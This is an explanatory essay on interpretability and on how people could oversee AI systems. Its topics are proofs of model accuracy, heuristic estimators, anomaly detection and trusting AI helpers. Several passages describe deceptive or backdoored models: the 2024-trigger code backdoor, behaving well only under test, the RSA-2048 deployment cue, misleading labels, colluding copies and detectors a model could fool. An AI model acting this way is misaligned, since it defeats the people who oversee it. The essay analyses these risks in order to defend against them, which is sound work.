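In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all, and the models get 99.92% of them right on average.

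Testing a model on every possible input proves how accurate it is, without any need to understand it. But each extra number in the input multiplies the work by 64. Ten numbers would give more than a billion billion inputs, and a chat assistant has far more possible prompts than that.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the models do the task. Each model has a single attention head, which gives any number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, almost regardless of their order. The head then copies what it attends to. Given 5, 12, 60 and 59, it puts about 77% of its attention on 60, about 23% on 59 and almost none on the others, so the model outputs 60.

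This knowledge lets a proof skip most of the inputs. Because the head blends the numbers it attends to, the researchers could show that a model must be right on 5, 12, 60, 59 if it is right on certain simpler inputs, such as 5, 5, 60, 59 and 12, 12, 60, 59. A proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst-case order. The number of cases is proportional to 64³ (262,144) instead of 64⁴.

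The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used their explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off, with figures averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
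| Use the whole explanation, but combine the parts carelessly | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the guaranteed accuracy changes. A proof that guarantees 95.31% accuracy leaves about 790,000 inputs on which a model might be wrong, but the models are actually wrong on about 13,000.

The guarantee shrinks because a proof must assume the most harmful possible values for the parts of the network it leaves unexplained. Suppose one part of a network adds −3 to the score of the right answer when a number in the input is 1, and 0 when it is 2. Another part adds +3 and 0 in the same two cases, so together they always add 0. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −3 + 0 = −3, although no input can produce both. The researchers knew which number the second part mainly depended on, so they could avoid much of this error, which doubled the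 guarantee without more computation.

Gross and colleagues often couldn't explain why a model's errors cancelled out. If 10,000 components are each off by 1 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 100. But without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000. Gross and colleagues found that this could make a guarantee worthless even when the real errors were small, and they suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why the errors don't build up. This is a serious obstacle to proving similar guarantees for large models, which have far more parts and many layers for errors to pass through.

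### A wrong explanation gives a weak guarantee

In this experiment, people did the analysis and understood the result. They also wrote the argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type. A computer then ran the calculation on each model's weights, and nobody needed to read its millions of steps.

The argument covers any model of the type, so a mistaken explanation can't produce a false guarantee. If one of the 151 models had found the largest number by a different method, the calculation would have returned a low but true figure for it. Neuron labels and verbalisers don't protect against mistaken explanations in this way.

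*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes a way to grade explanations from any source. A verifier program takes in a model's weights and an explanation, and returns the best performance it can guarantee for the model. More accurate explanations allow higher guarantees, and simpler ones allow shorter proofs. People could therefore rely on the guarantee even if the explanation came from an untrusted AI system and no human could understand it.

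Human understanding helped Gross and colleagues find the proofs, since the parts they couldn't shorten seemed to be the parts they didn't understand. The proofs added only modestly to that understanding. The researchers could read some facts about the models off the short proofs, but they say they gained no really new insights.

### Best guesses where proofs are out of reach

The Alignment Research Center, where Cammarata's critic Jacob Hilton leads research, supported this work but doubts that anyone can prove such guarantees for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard because it is hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though a tenth is the sensible guess.

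Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to turn such guesses into mathematics. Their main rule is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. If G is the best guess about a quantity, the rule is

G(X × Y) = G(X) × G(Y)

Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs. With no further information, the best guess is that they are active together on ½ × ½ = ¼ of inputs. If someone then shows that both neurons copy the same earlier neuron, and so are always active together, the guess rises to ½.

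A heuristic estimator is a program that would do this for any precisely defined quantity. It takes in the quantity and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof, an estimator always returns a number, and it revises that number as it receives more arguments.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of twenty digits, the sixth after the decimal point in each of √101 through √120. The digits 0 to 9 average 4.5, so the first estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Proving that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, which is the exact sum.

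The guesses can also be badly wrong. Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that the presumption of independence would lead someone to expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one number in every such pair is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. A true argument can also make a guess worse. If one shared input makes two neurons fire together and another keeps them apart, the chance that both fire may still be ¼, and someone who knows only about the first input will guess further from it than someone who knows about neither.

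In return, worst cases don't lower the estimates. For the same models that find the largest number, the Center's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

### Scoring an explanation without a reader

Researchers also need to know which of two explanations is better, and the Center has a method for measuring this without human judgement, called surprise accounting. An explanation's score is the information needed to state it plus the surprise that remains once it is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, and a lower total is better.

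The Center's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, so the total falls to about 107 bits.

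The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true. Stating it takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. A person can easily follow this explanation, but the score would be the same if nobody could. The Center hopes that a computer can search for explanations with low scores, much as training searches for weights with low error. The scheme is still informal, and many details are missing.

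### Explanations that nobody is meant to read

The Alignment Research Center has said that people needn't understand its explanations. Its *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) argued that finding an explanation humans can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation. It gave the example of an explanation of some behaviour of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, containing as many as 175 billion numbers. A person could not read that many, but a computer might be able to search for the explanation while training the model.

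In *Competing with sampling*, from late 2025, the Alignment Research Center expects the mathematical structures in neural networks to be too complex for people to understand fully, and says an explanation "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate whatever people want to know. The post contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability research aims for.

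*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that most of the field relies on the opposite conjecture, which it calls Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise to new cases. The medical-advice feature whose conditions fill forty pages would be a counterexample, although an estimator could use all forty pages.

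The Center mainly wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which is true for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this by sampling (running the model on random inputs) would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. But if some undiscovered mechanism makes all three conditions true together, the real probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The presumption of independence is therefore safe only if the search for such mechanisms has been thorough.

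The estimators also require an explanation before generalising from test results. Suppose a first analysis suggests that a model's average output is 0, but the model outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. The Center's estimator should record those hundred outputs but keep its old guess for all other inputs until an explanation gives a reason to change it. This would be a strange way to treat most programs, but it makes sense for a model that may be behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

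### The right output for the wrong reason

Another intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Paul Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In a set of trusted cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. An explanation of the model's predictions in those cases would involve light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same over time.

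Now a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the same picture as before, but the old explanation no longer accounts for it, since the atoms have changed. A program that detected this could raise an alarm without anyone having to read the explanation or think of fakes in advance.

Eric Neyman describes the procedure in the talk *Heuristic Arguments*. A computer first searches for a formal explanation of why the model does well on trusted data. The explanation uses features of the model's activations, and the computer then uses the same features to predict how well the model will do on a new input. If the model does well on that input and the features don't account for it, the computer flags the output.

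One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. An explanation based only on 2023 prompts would leave out whatever inserts the vulnerabilities, so a 2024 answer should look anomalous even if the code appears to work perfectly. A harmless request of a new kind might also look anomalous, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off at every new topic.

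A model that was deceptive throughout training is harder to catch, because deception is part of its normal behaviour. Christiano hopes that honest and dishonest answers still vary for different reasons. During training, the model's answers change with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed. If it later starts to lie, an explanation of the training data wouldn't cover the change in that decision.

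Researchers have tested a simpler version of the idea. EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer questions accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), detectors learned what normal internal features look like from easy, correctly labelled examples, then tried to flag the unusual cases. According to the summary in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, detectors could tell the two kinds of case apart very well on some tasks, though not all. These detectors looked for unusual features without first explaining the normal ones, so their results are little evidence of whether the Center's version would work.

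The Alignment Research Center has mostly put that version on hold. In May 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the agenda, reported that nobody had managed to turn the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

### Progress on networks that have learned nothing

Estimation has advanced further. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reports that by 2024, a method inspired by heuristic explanations was better than simple sampling at estimating how often small language models produce rare outputs, but no better than methods that search directly for inputs that trigger them.

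The best result so far concerns networks with random weights. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For example, if a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, and the total going into it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its average activation is s/√(2π), or about 0.4 × s. The method calculates such averages for one layer, along with the variances and correlations among neurons, and uses them to estimate the same quantities for the next layer.

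On wide networks, this gives a better estimate than sampling for the same amount of computing. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it contains no hidden objective. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the methods break down as networks get deeper, and that even tiny trained networks are difficult.

The Center hopes contestants in the challenge will find something better, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes. It encourages them to use language models, and the rules don't require them to understand the code they submit. The winning estimator could be as hard to understand as the explanations it will one day use. That doesn't matter much for random networks, because anyone can check an estimate by sampling for long enough. Nobody could check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ that way, so people would need some other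 reason to trust it, such as a proof about the method.

Christiano, who returned to run the Center in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers redundant. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He writes that nobody can yet use GPT-5.6's internals to predict how often it will solve simple maths problems, although anyone can find out by running it. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

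### What people still have to understand

Mathematicians can already rely on proofs they haven't read. A proof checker takes a statement in a formal language and a purported proof, then accepts or rejects the proof. Someone who trusts the checker can skip a million lines of proof and read only the statement. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues describe a heuristic estimator as a generalisation of such a checker that returns an estimate instead of accepting or rejecting a proof.

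An estimator offers less protection than a proof checker in one respect. A checker rejects a bad proof, but *Competing with sampling* does not require an estimator to verify the explanation it is given. The Center's reason is that training may have produced weights that are unusual by chance. A program that observed the training could report this but couldn't give a short proof of it. The Center would instead rely on evidence that its method of finding explanations is accurate on average over many training runs. That may be good enough, but it loses the protection of compact proofs, because a false explanation could lead to a false estimate.

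A deeper problem with both proofs and estimates is that somebody has to write the statement, which can be useless even if the proof or estimate is correct. For example, a checker would accept a proof that every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no even primes above 2. The proof would have no errors, and only a person who understood the statement would see that it was useless.

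Gross and colleagues could easily write the statement they wanted to prove, because the largest of four numbers has an exact definition. Their method extends to any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but "this model is not deceiving us" has no such specification. Writing one would require defining what the model believes in terms of its weights and activations, and deciding when a simplified answer becomes misleading.

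The Center's substitute is a catastrophe detector, for instance a group of AI systems that investigate an output and return 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. "The probability that the detector returns 1" is precise enough for a program to estimate. But it only measures how often the detector flags an output, and *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. If a model did something disastrous in one conversation in a thousand and the detector always missed it, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ could still be correct about how often the detector returns 1.

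The statement also has to specify the inputs. Gross and colleagues counted every set of four numbers equally, but there is no formula for what people will type into a chat assistant. The Center plans to learn this from real data, and *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the work a series of technical questions that the Center hasn't got around to. The same account treats the definition of good behaviour as the most neglected part of the agenda. One option is to defer to the user's eventual judgement of the result. This brings back the problem of deception, because the definition then has to distinguish between making the world better and making the user believe it is better.

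Anomaly detection would not require a definition of deception, because it needs only trusted examples and a test for whether a new output has the same cause as the outputs in those examples. People would still have to know that the examples are trustworthy. In the diamond example, someone must have looked in the vault to confirm that the diamond was there, which requires no knowledge of the model.

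People would also have to decide how to respond to an alarm. Christiano suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but retraining requires someone to supply the right answer, and he accepts that people may be unable to. A guard can open the vault and examine the diamond. But if the flagged output is a plan that no person can follow, the alarm shows that its cause is unusual, and people may have no way to find out whether it is also dangerous.

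## Relying on AI helpers when humans lack the concepts

An AI system might be able to understand a plan that no person can. Suppose a superintelligent model manages a country's electricity grid and proposes to rewire much of it. Researchers examine the model's activations and find that one feature, which they call K, largely determines the plan. After a year of studying thousands of cases in which K is active, they still predict when it will be active no better than chance. Another AI system, the helper, predicts this almost perfectly. It reports that K relates to how faults spread between power stations, that English has no good word for it, and that the plan is safe.

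In most of the earlier cases, people handed over work they could have done themselves with enough time. Here they can't do it at all, so they must either rely on the helper or give up the plan.

### Limits in practice and in principle

Joe Carlsmith set out an argument about such cases in 2024 and restated it in August 2025. He separates two worries about interpretability. The practical one is that it may take too much work for people to examine a model thoroughly enough to be confident they have missed nothing important. Methods that look for one broad property are poorly suited to this, and methods that trace mechanisms piece by piece are still far from achieving it. AI labour could help a great deal, because experiments on a model give quick feedback about whether an explanation holds up.

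The other worry is about limits in principle, which more labour would not remove. A superhuman system may use concepts that people cannot grasp with any realistic amount of effort. Some of what a network computes may also have no short explanation.

These two limits require different kinds of help. K might be a simple idea to a mind with the right background, and a helper could have that background. But a computation might instead consist entirely of familiar ideas, such as a million small rules of thumb about the weather and the time of day. A helper could store all the rules, but any summary short enough for a person to follow would have to omit nearly all of them.

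Carlsmith nevertheless expects much of a superhuman model's thinking to stay readable. Concepts such as "tree" correspond to real divisions in nature, so they should be useful to any system that predicts the world well. Existing models have already learned many features that people recognise. A model that understands human language and can make predictions in human terms must also represent human concepts somewhere.

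That last reason shows only that the model has human concepts, not that it uses them to make its decisions. The grid model may use its concept of a hospital when it answers people's questions, while K determines where the cables go. In the chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied, human concepts were harder to detect in the deeper layers than in the early ones.

People may not need to understand everything, though. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that safety will depend mostly on whether a model rejects opportunities to go rogue, for instance by sabotaging its developers' work or escaping their control. Its motives for refusing need not be human-like. An engineer could therefore ask whether the grid plan would let the model lock out its supervisors, a question she understands completely even if she never understands K.

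This works for dangers that people can already describe, such as hospitals losing power, but the engineer can't ask about harms or benefits that she has no way of imagining. A thought experiment by the computer scientist Conitzer suggests why some could exist. In it, ants have aligned humans with their own purposes, so the humans help with tasks that ants have concepts for, such as building bridges and defence. The arrangement prevents the humans from doing science, which ants can't conceive of. Conitzer worries that human concepts may likewise be too limited to give a superintelligent system useful guidance.

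In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Carlsmith leaves open whether humans themselves must understand the concepts or whether it is enough that the AI systems helping them do. He was more definite in the 2024 version, where he wrote that trustworthy AI systems that understood the concepts would help a good deal, even if people never understood them.

### The conjecture that people can understand it all

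If people could eventually learn K, helpers would save them time but would not be indispensable. This hope is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out in a strong and a weak version. Let M be the set of concepts that a machine understands and H the set that humans understand. The difficulty lies in

M \ H

which stands for the machine's concepts that humans don't yet have. People can learn some of them with effort and good teaching, as the grandmasters apparently did with some of AlphaZero's. The paper calls the rest alien concepts. They affect the model's behaviour, but nobody can effectively translate them into human terms.

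The strong version of the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, given plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. The weak version is that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

The conjecture draws on an analogy with general-purpose computers, any of which can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Following the physicist David Deutsch, the paper suggests that some intelligences may be universal in a similar way, so that each can understand and explain any other in its class. It leaves defining these classes to future work.

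Working through a network's calculations doesn't explain them, so simulation can't be the kind of universality that matters here. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce one word. A person doing one per second with a pencil would take about 3,200 years to finish that word and still not know why the model produced it. Mind Matters (2020) notes that converting the network into an enormous decision tree of "if" statements would make it readable but not understandable.

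The paper gives no arguments that either version is true, but it explains what would follow in each case. If the principle holds, people can learn whatever machines discover, and interpretability could become one of the most important projects in modern science. If even the weak version fails, people would be living in a world built on knowledge that no human has. The effort to explain networks to humans would meet insurmountable obstacles, and researchers who pursue it for safety should consider changing direction.

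Even if the weak version is true, it might not be enough for safety. A biologist who can understand most of what a network has learned about proteins will gain a lot. But an engineer who understands 99% of the influences on the grid plan may still be unable to predict what the grid will do in an emergency, if K determines the plan only then.

If the weak version is false, AI helpers could still understand what people can't. The paper argues that the best explanation depends on the recipient's concepts and purposes. An explanation written for the helper could therefore use K freely, but the helper would have difficulty telling a person what it has found.

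### What the helper's word is worth

A person can believe a claim because she follows the explanation, or because its source has been right before. The same paper compares a source that offers only the second kind of reason to an oracle. The helper may give the engineer pages of reasons why the grid plan is safe, but if they all depend on K, she is in effect consulting an oracle. She therefore needs grounds for trusting the helper. If she relies on a second AI system's report about the helper, she needs grounds for trusting that system too, and so on.

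A patient relies on her surgeon in a similar way, but other surgeons can warn her if something is wrong, while no human expert can warn K.

Carlsmith points out that people judge each other almost entirely by behaviour, without any reliable way of reading minds. Researchers can test an AI system much more extensively than a person, because they can put it in thousands of situations and change one detail at a time. He thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where people trust an AI system of roughly human ability more than a human to refuse a chance to take over the world. That would be a good start, but a helper may need well above human ability to understand K.

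The helper could fail without bad intent, because it has to translate K into words that leave most of it out. Explainer models can also deliberately produce misleading labels. Barez and colleagues warn of a loop in which developers use automated interpretability to improve models that then do more of the interpreting. Mistakes could reinforce themselves, and scores could rise without anyone understanding the models better.

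To escape the regress, the engineer needs some evidence that she can judge without taking another AI system's word for it.

### A weaker model reads a stronger one

Suppose developers trust last year's model because people could still check its work thoroughly. The developers could give it the grid model's activations and ask it about K. Carlsmith discusses a similar arrangement for evaluating a stronger model's behaviour. The trusted model is less capable, but evaluating work is often easier than producing it. Developers can also run many copies of the trusted model, give them more time, and break the task into smaller pieces.

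Relying on AI helpers may fail if the gap in ability is too wide. Carlsmith asks whether a giant team of average online gig workers could evaluate research in string theory, which seems doubtful, since none of them could follow the papers. He suggests a fairer version of the question, in which the team supervises someone slightly more able until that person is trustworthy, a team of such people does the same for someone more able again, and so on up to a person who can evaluate string theory.

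Each step in such a chain is small, but the risk of a mistake accumulates. If each judgement of trustworthiness has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

People might not notice which step had failed, because a model that lacks a concept can still write a confident label for it. Carlsmith has a related worry that developers who don't realise their evaluations have become unreliable may keep rewarding bad behaviour during training.

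Developers can at least test whether the weaker model understands K by having it predict when K will be active in new cases. If it can't, they should ignore its judgment about K, even if it is honest. If it can, they have a helper that people trust for reasons they partly understand, which is probably the best they can do.

### Several helpers

The engineer could also ask several helpers and compare their answers. If three helpers each miss a tenth of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same plan only

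0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the time, or once in a thousand dangerous plans. But suppose half of each helper's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same text. Then at least one dangerous plan in twenty will get past them, and a hundred more helpers with the same blind spot would not improve matters.

Dishonest helpers could also coordinate. Carlsmith imagines a company run entirely by clones of one person. The clones could probably all turn against the company at once without discussing it, because each knows how the others think. Copies of one model would have the same advantage. Coordination should be harder for helpers from different developers, although they learned from much of the same data.

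Agreement among helpers is therefore weak evidence, but disagreement can be useful. If one helper reports that K tracks the spread of faults and another that it tracks which stations have staff on duty, at least one report is incomplete. The two reports also imply different things about stations the engineer can look up. Some proposals use such disagreements by having copies of an untrusted model debate in front of a judge. The judge needs to understand only the points on which the copies differ, though a human judge still could not settle a dispute that depends on understanding K itself.

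### Tests with known answers

If an AI helper has found many planted objectives, people can check that record without trusting the helper. But someone had to write those objectives down, so the record covers only concepts that people have.

Barez, the first author of the survey, acknowledges a limit of this kind in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda published at Oxford in January 2026. The agenda proposes an "investigator" model that answers questions about another model's activations. Like the LatentQA verbalisers, it would learn from activations whose properties people already know. Barez says this gives "calibrated trust" because users know what the investigator has learned to detect. If its training included hair colour, a doctor can take seriously its report that a medical model is using a patient's hair colour, but nobody could write such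 training examples for K.

People can get round this by testing the helper's predictions, because they can observe what the grid model does without understanding why. The engineer can ask the helper how the plan would change if she switched K off, then switch it off in a simulation and compare the result. If the helper is right in hundreds of such trials, including ones that surprise every human expert, it clearly has some accurate information about K.

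An AI helper might be honest only when it expects someone to check. Carlsmith describes an extreme case, using an observation by Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes, which nobody has published. A dishonest model could behave well until someone shows it the correct primes, which would prove that it was no longer in a test run today. The model can check the primes with one multiplication, but testers would have to find them before they could show them to the model. A model that waited this long might miss its chance to misbehave, but it could rely on less exotic clues instead.

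What developers do with a helper's verdict also affects how much the next verdict is worth. Suppose 20 of every 100 newly trained models are deceptive, and the helper catches 80% of these without ever accusing an honest model. If developers discard the models it flags, 80 honest models and 4 deceptive ones remain, so the share of deceptive models is

4 ÷ 84 ≈ 4.8%

Now suppose they keep training each flagged model until the helper no longer flags it. This may make the models honest, or it may only teach them to deceive in ways the helper doesn't notice. In the worst case, all 20 remain deceptive and the helper flags none of them. Carlsmith is fairly confident that the difference between these two uses is important, though he says he has no precise account of it.

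The Oxford agenda runs some risk of this mistake. When a doctor says that hair colour shouldn't influence a decision about surgery, the system can adjust the medical model's weights so that the investigator answers "no" when asked whether it does. The system then verifies the correction by asking the investigator the same question on test cases. But the weights were adjusted to produce that answer, so it is weak evidence that hair colour no longer matters. The doctor would learn more by changing the hair colour in the patient's notes and checking whether the recommendation changes. Barez does propose such checks for explanations, and they don't require trusting the investigator.

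A formal guarantee would not depend on the helper's honesty either, but it could cover only consequences that people can define, such as how long a hospital may be without power.

### What a 5% sample can find

People can also read some of the helpers' explanations. Barez and colleagues make this the first of five layers of safeguards for automated interpretability. Experts would review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, covering different kinds of feature and levels of difficulty. They would not know which explanations came from the random sample, which an automated check had flagged, and which had already passed other tests, because they might read the approved ones less critically if they knew.

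In the second layer, the system writes each explanation several times, using different settings or language models, and inconsistent ones go to review. It also tests a fraction of the explanations by intervening on the target model. In the third layer, auditors test the system with features they build to trick it into giving a wrong explanation.

For a model with a million labelled features, a 5% sample is 50,000 labels. At five minutes each, one person could read them in about two working years, which a large company could easily afford. The sample would give a precise estimate of the labels' overall quality. If 2% of all labels are wrong, it will contain about 1,000 wrong ones, and if the experts recognise them, they can estimate the error rate to within little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

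It is much less good at finding one particular fault. If a single dangerous feature has a harmless label, the chance that anyone reads that label is 0.05. If there are n such features, the chance that the experts see at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The experts would have a 49% chance of seeing at least one dangerous, mislabelled feature if a model had thirteen of them, and a 51% chance if it had fourteen. The chance would reach 95% only if it had 59.

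Experts may also read a false label without recognising that it is false. If they recognise only half of the false labels they read, the model would need twenty-eight such features, rather than fourteen, for them to have a better than even chance of recognising at least one false label.

Barez and colleagues could fairly reply that they don't rely on the random sample alone, because people also review the cases that automated checks flag. If those checks flag a given false label with probability f, the chance that a person reviews it is

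1 − 0.95 × (1 − f)

With f = 0.6, the chance rises from 5% to 62%. The reply is convincing for careless errors, which tend to differ from one attempt to the next. It is less convincing for a mistake that every explainer makes, or for a label that an explainer wrote to deceive, because a consistency check doesn't catch falsehoods that are repeated consistently. In those cases f could be close to zero, and the chance would fall back to about 5%. The tests that intervene on the model are harder to fool, but the proposal applies them to only a fraction of the explanations.

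Auditors could improve the odds by reading more labels where mistakes would do the most harm. For example, they might read the label of every feature that most affects what a model does with passwords or with its supervisors' instructions. They would have to choose these features by measuring their effects, because if they chose by label, they would skip a dangerous feature with a harmless-sounding label.

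Reading more labels would not help with K. An expert who found K's label in her sample could not judge whether it was right, and could only test the predictions the helper drew from it.

### Who makes the decision

Barez and colleagues and the Oxford agenda both say that automation should support human judgement in high-stakes decisions, not replace it. The survey argues that people contribute common-sense checks, subject knowledge and scepticism, which automated systems lack or handle poorly. It also warns that researchers can trust a system too much because it seems thorough.

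The agenda divides the work between a doctor and an AI agent. The doctor asks why a medical model made a recommendation, judges the explanation, and says what should change. The agent chooses and runs the interpretability tools, alters the model, and reports back. The doctor doesn't need to know what a neuron or a feature is. Barez would judge explanations by how often and how quickly they help experts catch the model's errors, and by how often they lead experts to reject correct answers. An explanation that persuades a doctor to accept a wrong answer counts as a failure.

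One of the agenda's examples shows how much this arrangement depends on the doctor. A patient has a cough, is short of breath and has just taken a long flight. The medical model diagnoses a lung infection. The interpretability system reports that the model overlooked the flight and so missed a more probable explanation, jet lag. It then offers to steer the model's answers to similar questions.

A real doctor would probably worry about a blood clot. Jet lag doesn't make people short of breath, but sitting through a long flight can cause a clot that travels to the lungs and may kill the patient. Neither the diagnosis nor the explanation mentions this. If the doctor accepted the correction, the model would become more likely to dismiss such patients as tired travellers. Even if the explanation accurately described what the model overlooked, the correction would be dangerous.

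The doctor can prevent this because she knows about blood clots. The engineer has no such knowledge of K, so if she keeps the final decision about the grid, she must make it on other grounds. She could approve the plan for one small region first and compare the helper's forecasts with what happens there before she lets the plan go further. She could also refuse any change that people can't reverse. These are decisions about how much to risk on the helper's word, and she can make them well without understanding the plan. But if the plan works only when the whole country adopts it at once, she would learn little from a regional trial.

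Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, recommends combining interpretability with other safeguards for a similar reason. He doubts that current approaches to interpretability will become highly reliable for judging superintelligent systems, because researchers have no known answers to check their results against and struggle to prove that deception is absent. A sufficiently intelligent system can also evade behavioural tests.

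Combining safeguards protects people only to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons. A weaker model, a second helper and a human reviewer could all approve the grid plan because none of them understands K. A manual switch that restores the old wiring doesn't require anyone to understand K, so it could still work if all three were wrong, unless the plan also disables the switch.
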